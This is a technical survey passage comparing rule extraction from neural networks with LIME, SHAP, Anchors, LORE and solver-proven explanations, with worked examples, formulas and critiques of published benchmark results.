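This measure compares predictions, so it can miss large differences between the rules. In the data for Function 2, a condition on commission can replace one on salary without changing any predictions, but a reader would draw different conclusions from the two rule sets. *xDNN(ASP)* addresses this by also reporting how often each input appears in the rules from each of five training runs.

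### Five extractors on fifteen datasets

Vilone and Longo compared five methods on 15 public datasets with between 12,330 and 581,012 cases. The networks had two hidden layers with 2 to 256 units each. TREPAN and RxREN appear in earlier sections. The other three methods are:

- **C4.5Rule-PANE** adds randomly generated cases to the training data, labels everything with the network's predictions, and learns rules with C4.5.
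- **REFNE** generates cases in the same way, then looks for combinations of at most three attribute values for which the network always predicts the same class.
- **RxNCM** is a variant of RxREN that also uses the cases that the network classifies correctly.

Vilone and Longo measured the number of rules, conditions per rule, coverage, overlap, the share of classes with a rule, accuracy, fidelity and robustness. The last of these is meant to show how well predictions withstand small random changes to the inputs. Their figures for the 15 datasets give these averages, with the median for the number of rules:

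| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 100% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 2,885 |
| TREPAN | 100% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 3 |
| RxREN | 99.7% | 49.2% | 46.4% | 1 |
| RxNCM | 95.4% | 39.9% | 41.0% | 2 |
| REFNE | 58.5% | 38.3% | 39.1% | 8,467 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every dataset, but it produces thousands of rules, which is too many to read. RxREN and RxNCM produce short rule sets, but these match the network on fewer than half of the cases on average. Both methods examine each attribute separately and miss combinations.

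Vilone and Longo used the Friedman test to check whether one method was better overall. For each dataset, the test ranked the methods on each of the eight measures and calculated whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Only the credit card data gave a p-value below the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.033), with REFNE as the worst method. In 15 independent tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about half the time. Vilone and Longo concluded that no method is always superior.

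This conclusion follows largely from the design of the test, because a method that does well on fidelity and badly on size ends up in the middle. A Friedman test on fidelity alone, across the 15 datasets, gives a statistic of about 42 and a p-value far below 0.001. The methods clearly differ, and which is best depends on what the user needs. Vilone and Longo also pooled all the results into one test and report a statistic of −1414, which must be a mistake because this statistic can't be negative. *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence* (Vilone, Rizzo and Longo, 2020) had compared four methods on six measures and concluded the opposite, that such measures can identify superior methods.

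Adding up ranks also gives methods credit for failing. REFNE found no rules for a chess dataset but scored a perfect 1.0 for robustness, because an empty rule set always produces the same answer. The same happened with a mushroom dataset in the study by Kopanja and colleagues.

Some individual figures are doubtful too. On the room data, C4.5Rule-PANE had an accuracy of 94.9% and a fidelity of 99.4%. The network's accuracy on the same cases must therefore have been between 94.3% and 95.4%, by the fidelity bound. Vilone and Longo list 90.5% and 99.2% for it, so those figures must come from other cases. TREPAN's rules for the same data reportedly predict only one of the two classes, yet cover every case and are 99.3% accurate. That can't be true if RxREN's single rule, which also predicts only one class, is right 75.5% of the time. The counts for TREPAN may leave out some rules, in which case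 its trees are larger than they seem.

Kopanja and colleagues (2025) tested each measure separately and found statistically significant differences between the methods in size on all eight datasets, and in accuracy and fidelity on all but the mushroom data, where several methods were nearly perfect. The ordinary tree ranked first for accuracy and fidelity, RxREN for the number of rules and REFNE for the length of the rules. But with 100 repetitions, even tiny differences become significant, and repetitions on the same data do not show how the methods would rank on other datasets. The test-data problem also makes the fidelity ranking unreliable.

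### Why results for breast cancer are hard to compare

The Wisconsin breast cancer data are among the most common test data for rule extraction and come in two versions. One has 699 tumours with nine measurements, each originally a score from 1 to 10, and the other has 569 tumours with 30 measurements calculated from images. Papers often call either version just "breast cancer". *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) uses the same name for an unrelated dataset of 286 cases.

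| Source | Data | Test | Accuracy of rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamruzzaman and Hasan (REANN) | 699 tumours | one division, 349 test cases | 96.3% | 1 rule and a default |
| Johansson and colleagues | 699 tumours | tenfold cross-validation, ten times | 95.4% | tree of size 19.9 |
| Alsowail and colleagues | 569 tumours | apparently 171 test cases | 92% | 4 rules |

The results in this table are not comparable enough to show that REANN is the best method. The third row uses different data, and its four rules appear to have been chosen with the help of the test cases. The first two rows use the same tumours, but one figure comes from a single division of the data and the other is an average over 100 tests. With 349 test cases, chance can move an accuracy of 96% by two percentage points in either direction, which is more than the difference between the rows.

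The networks also differ. REANN pruned its network to one hidden unit, and its rules depend on how it grouped that unit's activations. Johansson and colleagues did not prune their networks or discretise activations, and their tree learner set the thresholds on the inputs. Two rule sets can therefore differ because of the network, the discretisation or the extraction method, and the cause cannot be identified from the accuracies.

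Of the three, only Johansson and colleagues give enough figures to judge the rules as an explanation. Their network's accuracy and their tree's fidelity were both 97.1%. By the formula for two classes, the tree repeated about four fifths of the network's errors. Alsowail and colleagues don't report fidelity, so the same calculation isn't possible for their four rules. A fair comparison would need to use the same trained network and test cases for every method.

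## How do extracted rules compare with LIME and SHAP?

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by giving each feature a number. Like pedagogical extraction, they use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can explain a small network without pruning it first.

### LIME: a linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Even if a model's output is a complicated function of its inputs, it may be nearly a straight line close to one particular case. LIME fits that line:

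1. Describe the case by simple features that are either present or absent, such as the words in a message.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing features at random, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted outputs, using at most K features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

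In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

```
Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²      where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

The sum runs over the variants z, f(z) is the probability the model gives the class in question, and D is the distance between z and the original case x. The user chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a variant at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has 0.02.

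In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. Despite this accuracy, a few LIME explanations were enough to show that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured the fit of LIME explanations for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts income on the Adult data. The typical explanation reproduced about 55% of the variation in the forest's output around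 a case, and a fifth of the explanations reproduced less than half.

### SHAP: dividing up the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on the Shapley value, which Alsowail and colleagues used to rank rules. Here the players are the features:

```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of the features other than i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the case and the rest take values from a background dataset. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is the change in the average output when feature i is revealed next. The Shapley value φᵢ is therefore the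 average change that feature i causes.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only these values have three properties at once, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the average output add up to the model's output for the case.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

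LIME also explains an output as a sum, but its weights are a matter of judgement, so it can violate the first and third properties. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style regression does produce Shapley values if each variant has this weight:

```
weight of a variant that keeps s of M features  =  (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]
```

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a variant that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a variant that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME would give the one-feature variant very little weight because it is so far from the original. This regression is called Kernel SHAP.

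The exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᴹ subsets. The nine attributes in the Function 2 data have 512 subsets, few enough to calculate easily, but 30 attributes would have more than a billion. SHAP then has to sample the subsets, and usually the background data too.

### Equal credit for AND and OR

Suppose a model has two true/false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and all four combinations are equally common in the background data. One version of the model answers "yes" only if both inputs are true (AND), and another answers "yes" if at least one is true (OR). For a case with both inputs true, the average outputs are:

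| Features that keep their value | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x₁ only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| x₂ only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Feature x₁ comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is:

```
AND:  ½ × (0.50 − 0.25) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.375
OR:   ½ × (1.00 − 0.75) + ½ × (1.00 − 1.00) = 0.125
```

By symmetry, x₂ gets the same. Both models therefore produce an explanation in which the two features share the credit equally, and neither explanation states how the features combine. The rules do:

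```
AND:  IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN yes
OR:   IF x₁ THEN yes
      IF x₂ THEN yes
```

Whether the rule is AND or OR matters to anyone who wants to change the decision. If "yes" means that a bank refuses a loan, and the inputs are high debt and a short job history, an applicant with both problems needs to fix only one of them under AND but both under OR.

LIME can be even worse at distinguishing the AND and OR models. If it weights all four combinations equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, and only the constant differs. If σ is set so that the weight halves with each feature removed, the coefficients are 0.67 each for AND and 0.33 each for OR.

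A reader who knows that the background is uniform could still work out from the SHAP values which model is AND and which is OR. This is not possible in general, as Function 2 shows. Suppose the background data contain equal numbers of people in each of the three age groups and, within each group, in each of four salary bands between 25,000 and 125,000. Half of them are in Group A. Take two people who both earn 60,000, one aged 30 and the other aged 65. Both are in Group A, and their SHAP values are identical:

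| | Age | Salary | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, earns 60,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Aged 65, earns 60,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

But a raise of 25,000 would leave the first person in Group A and move the second to Group B. The rules that Lu and colleagues extracted show this because they give the salary range for Group A as 50,000 to 100,000 for people under 40 and 25,000 to 75,000 for people of 60 or over.

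### Where attributions are shorter

Attributions work best when each feature has its own separate effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's score is x₁ + x₂, and the class is "yes" if the score is above 1. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the weight times the feature's distance from its average. A case with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4 therefore has the explanation

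```
score 1.3  =  average 1.0  +  0.4 from x₁  −  0.1 from x₂
```

Two numbers account for the whole score. Ordinary conjunctive rules have to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase:

```
IF x₁ > 0.1 AND x₂ > 0.9 THEN yes
IF x₁ > 0.2 AND x₂ > 0.8 THEN yes
…
IF x₁ > 0.9 AND x₂ > 0.1 THEN yes
```

These nine rules are always correct when they apply, but they miss 5% of all inputs. Even 99 such rules would miss 0.5%. An oblique rule would be exact, but it would only repeat the formula.

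SHAP handles curved effects as easily as linear ones when the features are independent and their effects add up. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *φ-Table* that each SHAP value is then the feature's own term minus that term's average. If a model adds a smooth curve for age to a smooth curve for income, SHAP explains each applicant's prediction with two numbers, while rules would need many small steps to approximate the curves.

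The advantage shrinks when someone wants to explain the whole model. The usual global summary ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first without having any overall direction. In their example, the output depends on the square of one feature, so very low and very high values raise it. If that feature were age, the ranking would show that age matters but not that the output is higher for the youngest and oldest people. Kim and colleagues add a regression coefficient to show direction, but it is zero for this feature. Two rules, one for each end of the range, would describe the pattern.

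### Running the explanation again

LIME draws its variants at random, so a second run on the same case can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this uncertainty. SHAP has a similar problem when it samples subsets or background data.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and the same cases, with 100 background rows each time. In one example, the model refused a loan with high confidence. The three main reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

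How often the most important feature changes between runs depends on the data. With the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, it differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of the runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several features have similar importance values, because a small shift is then enough to swap them.

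The choice of 100 background rows is a likelier cause of the result on Give Me Some Credit than the sampling of subsets. The data have ten features and therefore 1,024 subsets, and Kernel SHAP could use up to that many in the experiment, so sampling them probably doesn't explain the result. Replacing the random background rows with cluster averages made the runs much more alike. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on this dataset, the top three features then differed from those for the full background by more than the study's threshold. Using a larger background sample is safer but takes longer.

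More reassuringly, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP was perfectly stable on two datasets because its values hardly varied between runs. Patel ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on 120 people from the Adult data. Age's contribution, as a share of the total contribution of all features, varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. Even so, the top three features typically stayed the same between runs of either method. Patel did not give the methods equal computing budgets, so the comparison applies only to the settings Patel used.

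Patel also divided age into 3, 5 or 10 ranges and replaced each person's age with the middle of its range before passing it to the trained forest. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the ranges, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value of age shifted more than it normally would between runs. LIME's values usually changed less than they did between two ordinary runs. This does not make LIME more reliable, because SHAP values must add up to the model's output and so reflect any change in it, while LIME's constant term can absorb the change.

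An extracted rule set avoids part of this problem, because everyone who looks up the same case finds the same rules. But running the extraction twice can also produce different rules, because the clusters in NeuroRule (1995) depend on the order of the training cases and TREPAN generates random queries. Retraining the network can change both kinds of explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that, on the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the SHAP values more than rerunning SHAP did.

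### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both test the model on artificial cases. SHAP may combine one person's salary with another person's commission, and LIME changes features independently, so many of these cases could never occur. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves differently on artificial cases, so that its explanations look harmless. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for ways to defeat the attack.

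In principle, the same trick should work against any extraction method that relies on artificial cases, including TREPAN. A surrogate fitted only to real cases is less vulnerable, because it is trained on the model's decisions about real people. Exact extraction from the weights is the strongest defense, since the rules must reproduce the model's behavior on both real and artificial cases. However, the auditor needs the weights, which a dishonest developer is unlikely to provide, and the full rule list may be too long to search by eye.

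### A benchmark with known answers

It is hard to test an attribution on real data because nobody knows the correct numbers. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three artificial tasks in which a known formula determines the classes, so that one can calculate how much each feature should matter. Each task has 20 features, most of them irrelevant. The benchmark includes five methods, one of them Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a filtered estimate of the model's slope. For three of the methods, the results were:

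| Task | Measure | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rank correlation with correct answer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | Credit given to irrelevant features | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| Non-linear | Rank correlation with correct answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| | Credit given to irrelevant features | 24% | 41% | 62% |
| Interactions | Rank correlation with correct answer | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
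| | Credit given to irrelevant features | 40% | 50% | 63% |

LIME did well on the linear task, as expected of a linear method. On the task with interactions, where the classes depend on products such as x₀ × x₁, it did little better than sharing the credit equally among all 20 features, which would have given at least 70% of it to irrelevant ones.

Katakam's AGOP-IxG led on seven of the nine comparisons. In the other two, which counted how many of the most important features a method found, LIME led on the linear task and SHAP led by a negligible margin on the non-linear one. But the tests favour AGOP-IxG, because on the two harder tasks the "correct" answer is the slope of the formula multiplied by the feature's value, which is close to what AGOP-IxG calculates.

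The correct answers also come from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. The networks fitted their training data perfectly even though the labels contained deliberate errors, so they must have learned some of those errors, possibly by using irrelevant features. A method that reported this faithfully would have scored lower. For rule extraction, Zhou described the same confusion between explaining the data and explaining the network.

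On two real datasets, Katakam replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. The methods performed almost equally well. On Adult, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from an average case to the actual one, came first and AGOP-IxG came last. LIME came first on the credit card data. No attribution method was best on every dataset, and choosing one for its performance on a different kind of data would be risky. The networks had four hidden layers of 64 to 256 units each, so the results may not apply to small networks.

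### Rules and attributions side by side

*A Comparative Analysis of SHAP, LIME, ANCHORS, and DICE* (Raufi, Finnegan and Longo, 2024) compares the four methods' explanations of a neural network on the same test cases. The network was trained on 25,128 transactions to detect credit card fraud. Anchors finds a rule for a single prediction, and DiCE looks for changes to a case that would change its class. SHAP, LIME and Anchors performed better than DiCE on stability, separability (whether different cases get different explanations) and similarity (whether similar cases get similar explanations).

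These measures don't measure whether an explanation is true of the network. A method that always gave the same meaningless explanation would be perfectly stable. The results therefore suggest that a rule for one prediction can be about as consistent as an attribution, but they aren't evidence that either is faithful. They also don't cover global rule sets, since none of the four methods extracts one.

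Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested faithfulness more directly by using the explanations to make predictions. They trained a model on each of three credit datasets and produced explanations for cases that it classified as positive, such as refused loans. They then applied the explanations to the test data. If a case matched an explanation but the model did not classify it as positive, that was a false positive:

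| Explanation | FICO | German Credit | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |
| Rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference is large, but the models were themselves sets of rules. Each rule explanation was one of the model's own rules, in some versions with extra conditions, so it could not produce a false positive. Exact rules from a small ReLU network would also produce no false positives on that network, but a surrogate tree would produce some, because some of its rules would cover cases that the network classifies differently. The test therefore shows how misleading LIME can be when read as a rule, but not how much better extracted rules would be.

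The comparison also puts LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME is designed to describe one case, not to classify others. Zhong and colleagues could include it only because its output can take the form of conditions. They left out SHAP because it gives feature importances but no conditions to apply.

A rule with no false positives can still be uninformative. Zhong and colleagues added unnecessary conditions to their rules to stop competitors from copying a lender's model. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, an applicant might receive the explanation "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who meets both conditions, but the applicant could easily conclude that turning 21 would help.

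Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, compared the length and correctness of explanations on 22 datasets. They designed a network whose units compute AND and OR in a weighted form of Łukasiewicz logic, so that each prediction comes with a single conjunctive rule. For correctness, they disturbed one feature at a time and checked whether the features that the explanation called important were also those that most affected the model's performance:

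| | Logic network's rules | SHAP on a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Size of explanation | 14.8 conditions | 21.3 features |
| Correctness, by rank | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Correctness, by amount | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Time | 270 s | 6,005 s |

The correctness scores are mixed and come from two different models, so they can't show which form of explanation is better. The sizes of the explanations are not quite comparable either. SHAP gives every feature a number, but a reader can stop after the largest three, whereas leaving conditions out of a rule may make it false. One rule explaining a house price had eight conditions, including an average number of bedrooms between 1.053 and 1.114. Such a rule is precise, but it applies to few other houses and does not show which conditions matter most. An attribution would show that but omit the limits on each feature.

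None of these studies applies LIME, SHAP and extracted rules to the same small network. Such a test would take little computation, since exact SHAP values and exact rules can both be computed for a network with ten inputs and ten hidden units. A fair test could use each kind of explanation to answer the same question, such as whether changing one input will change the class, and count the correct answers.

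### The case for attributions

The strongest practical argument for LIME and SHAP is that they work with almost any model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception, a large image-recognition network, and it took about ten minutes per image. But exact extraction with EC-DT becomes impractical at about 30 hidden units, and rule sets for photographs can contain thousands of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to explain a complex model faithfully as a whole, even when one can explain its behavior around a single case. This argument is weaker for a small network, where exact rules are available.

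Attributions also don't require dividing continuous inputs into intervals, so they avoid the limits this places on NeuroRule's (1995) rules. But Patel points out that the standard LIME software divides each continuous feature into four ranges unless the user turns this off.

Finally, attributions provide different information from rules. A SHAP value measures how much a feature moved the output away from the background average. Suppose the AND model approves loans for people who have a job and no earlier default, and 90% of the background population has a job but only half has no default. For an approved applicant, having a job gets a SHAP value of 0.075 and having no default gets 0.475. The rule shows that both conditions are equally necessary, but not that having no default is mainly what sets this applicant apart, since most people have a job.

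## How do extracted rules compare with rules for a single prediction?

A global rule set can also explain a single prediction, through the rule that covers the case. But extraction methods choose their rules for all inputs together, so one refused applicant may have no rule, a very long one, or one that doesn't match the network's behavior. Local rule methods start from the case and look for a rule that explains it. Unlike attributions, these rules give explicit conditions, but the methods differ in how certain it is that the network's behavior matches the rule.

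### Anchors: rules that usually hold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, followed up LIME with a method that finds a rule for one prediction. The case must meet the rule's conditions, and as long as these hold, changing the other features should rarely change the class. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method, gives the formal definition. In words:

```
precision = share of perturbed inputs meeting the rule that get the same class as the case
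coverage  = share of all inputs that meet the rule

anchor = the rule with the highest coverage for which P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ
```

The perturbed inputs are artificial variants of the case. If τ is 0.95 and δ is 0.05, the method must establish with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the variants that meet the rule keep the predicted class.

As an example, take the population from the previous section, with equal numbers of people in three age groups and four salary bands, and a network that has learned Function 2. For a 30-year-old who earns 60,000 and is in Group A, some possible rules are:

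| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Age under 40 | 50% | 33% |
| Salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 67% | 50% |
| Age under 40, salary 50,000 to 75,000 | 100% | 8% |
| Age under 40, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 100% | 17% |

The last two rules are precise enough, and the last one is the anchor because it covers more people. It matches the extracted rules for this age group, but the other five sixths of the population need other anchors.

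Coverage can be far lower. If a rule has six independent conditions, each true of a third of people, it covers one person in 729. The method can still measure the rule's precision accurately because it can generate as many artificial inputs as necessary, so a precision of 95% does not show that the rule applies to many real people.

The search builds the rule one condition at a time:

1. Start with no conditions.
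2. Try adding each condition that is true of the case. For each candidate, generate inputs that meet the conditions and vary in their other features, and run the model on them.
3. Keep the most precise candidates, and repeat until a rule reaches the threshold.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the method, looks for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. It uses Hoeffding bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value, to decide when one condition is better than the others. To estimate a single rule's precision to within t, with a probability of error of at most δ, the bound requires

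```
n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)
```

samples. For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 738. With 20 candidates, one step could take about 15,000 runs of the model, which is very little work for a small network but a lot for a large one.

The Alan Turing Institute lists other limits of the method, including the need to divide continuous features into ranges. The search may also find no suitable rule if the threshold is too strict. If one class is very common, the threshold can be too easy to meet. For example, if 96% of the perturbed inputs get the same class as the case, a rule with no conditions already meets a 95% threshold, like the constant rules in the section on fidelity.

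### LORE: a local tree with counterfactual rules

LORE, by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, fits a decision tree to artificial neighbours of the case. A genetic algorithm generates these neighbours by repeatedly combining and changing artificial cases and keeping the most useful ones. The neighbours should be similar to the original case, but the model should assign some of them to a different class so that the tree can learn where the class changes.

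Suppose a network refuses an applicant with an income of 25,000 and debts of 12,000. The local tree might give these invented rules:

```
IF income ≤ 30,000 AND debt > 10,000   THEN refuse
IF income ≤ 30,000 AND debt ≤ 10,000   THEN approve
IF income > 30,000                     THEN approve
```

The first rule covers the applicant and explains the refusal. The other two are counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would lead to approval. The applicant could reduce the debt to 10,000 or earn more than 30,000. An anchor gives only the first kind of rule.

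The tree is a surrogate, so its rules may be wrong. A simple way to check a counterfactual rule is to change the applicant's data as the rule specifies and run the network again.

### The ILLUME comparison

In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) compared Anchors and LORE with rules from global surrogate trees. Their own method, ILLUME, trains a neural network that gives each case its own linear transformation. It then fits one tree to the transformed data and translates the tree's conditions back into ranges of the original features. They also tested a tree that used the same linear transformation for all cases and one that used the original features.

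They used 18 public datasets. The models they explained were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so the results may not apply to neural networks. The averages were:

| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| Tree after one linear transformation | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Tree on the original features | 0.439 | 0.605 |
| Anchors | 0.221 | 0.600 |
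| LORE | 0.225 | 0.500 |

Robustness measures how similar a case's explanation is to those of its nearest neighbours with the same predicted class. The global trees have an advantage because cases in the same leaf get the same rule, or a similar one in ILLUME. Anchors and LORE generate new random inputs for each case, so two almost identical cases can get different rules.

In this study, faithfulness is the correlation between how much the explanations for two cases differ and how much the model's outputs for those cases differ. It does not measure whether the model's outputs follow the rules. On this measure, Anchors did about as well as an ordinary surrogate tree.

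When a tree and the model disagreed about a case, Piaggesi and colleagues also helped the tree by using the explanation of the nearest case that had the same predicted class and that the tree got right. For the tree on the original features, this borrowed rule comes from another leaf, so the case must fail at least one of the rule's conditions. The bank could tell an applicant that it refused them because their debt exceeds 10,000 when it doesn't. The reported figures are also the best over all the settings tried, which favours methods with more settings to adjust.

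### Proven explanations

A solver can prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, did this for small neural networks. They start with all the feature values of a case and remove as many as possible without losing the guarantee. The values that remain, C, are an explanation of class c if

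```
C  AND  (the network's equations)  AND  (class is not c)
```

has no solution. A solution would be a counterexample, an input with the same values that gets a different class.

The network's equations must be in a form that the solver can handle. Each ReLU unit gets two non-negative numbers, y and s, and a switch z that is 0 or 1:

```
weighted sum + bias = y − s
if z = 1, then y = 0
if z = 0, then s = 0
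```

For example, if the sum is 3, the unit's output y is 3 and s is 0. If the sum is −2, y is 0 and s is 2. The constraints are linear apart from the switches, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables are whole numbers, can search for a counterexample.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs between 0 and 4:

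```
h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, otherwise class 2
```

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 3, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is 1. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues tries to remove each value in turn:

| Value to remove | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 3 | None, because h₂ is always 0 | Remove it |
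| x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 3 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 4 gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 | Keep it |
| x₃ = 3 | x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 | Keep it |

The explanation is "x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3". It is subset-minimal, meaning that without either value, the prediction would no longer be guaranteed. But trying to remove x₂ first gives "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3", and trying to remove x₃ first gives "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1". All three explanations are correct, so a reader who sees only the first could wrongly conclude that x₁ does not affect the prediction.

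These explanations also fix exact values, so they apply to very few other cases if the features are continuous. Kolárik and colleagues describe more general forms, including ranges and weighted sums. For the example network, the shares of the input space that they cover are:

| Rule for class 1 | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 AND x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 1 AND x₃ ≥ 3 | 19% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
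| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The first three rules are theirs. Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ into h₁ ≥ 4h₂ gives the last rule, which describes every input in class 1. For this tiny network, the global rule is therefore as certain as the local ones and covers many more inputs, although it is oblique.

### Network sizes and running times

Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units on twelve datasets. They looked for a subset-minimal explanation of each case, and also for the smallest possible one, which is much harder to find. These are averages per case for five of the datasets, using a MILP solver on a laptop:

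| Dataset | Features | Values in subset-minimal explanation | Time | Values in smallest explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
| Glass | 9 | 7.8 | 0.15 s | 7.7 | 0.29 s |
| Heart | 13 | 8.1 | 0.15 s | 7.1 | 1.01 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | not finished | over 30 min in total |

The explanations take little time to compute, but many are long. On average across the datasets, they kept 60.5% of the feature values. On nine of the twelve datasets, at least one case needed every value, so its explanation only restates the network's prediction for that exact case.

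Predictions on images were harder to explain. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguish two handwritten digits, an explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the 784 pixels on average. The solver found no smallest explanation within an hour. The order in which pixels were removed also affected what people could learn from the explanation. Starting removal at the top left corner left mainly the bottom part of the image, while removing pixels far from the centre first gave a different, equally valid explanation.

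The difficulty of finding counterexamples limits all such methods, as it does the checking of extracted rules. Later methods reduce this work. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, first looks for an explanation in a simplified network and adds detail only where necessary. This took 41% less time than the standard method on handwritten digits, 36% less on small photographs and 56% less on traffic signs.

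*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses one solver query instead of a separate query for each feature, and derives a more general rule from the solver's proof that no counterexample exists. In tests on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, this method scaled better with image size than VeriX, which runs a query for each pixel. But its running time grew faster than VeriX's as the network became deeper.

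Some methods guarantee the class only for inputs within a set distance of the case being explained. Kolárik and colleagues call this a distance-restricted explanation. The guarantee is weaker because an applicant who shares all the listed values may still get a different decision if their income is far from the original applicant's.

### How often the model contradicts LIME and Anchors

A solver can also check the explanations of other methods, by searching for counterexamples. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave this explanation:

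```
IF NOT hair AND NOT milk AND NOT toothed AND NOT fins THEN reptile
```

The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which raises the model's score for amphibians, and Anchors left this feature out. The solver's explanation is longer:

```
IF NOT feathers AND NOT milk AND backbone AND NOT fins AND no legs AND tail THEN reptile
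```

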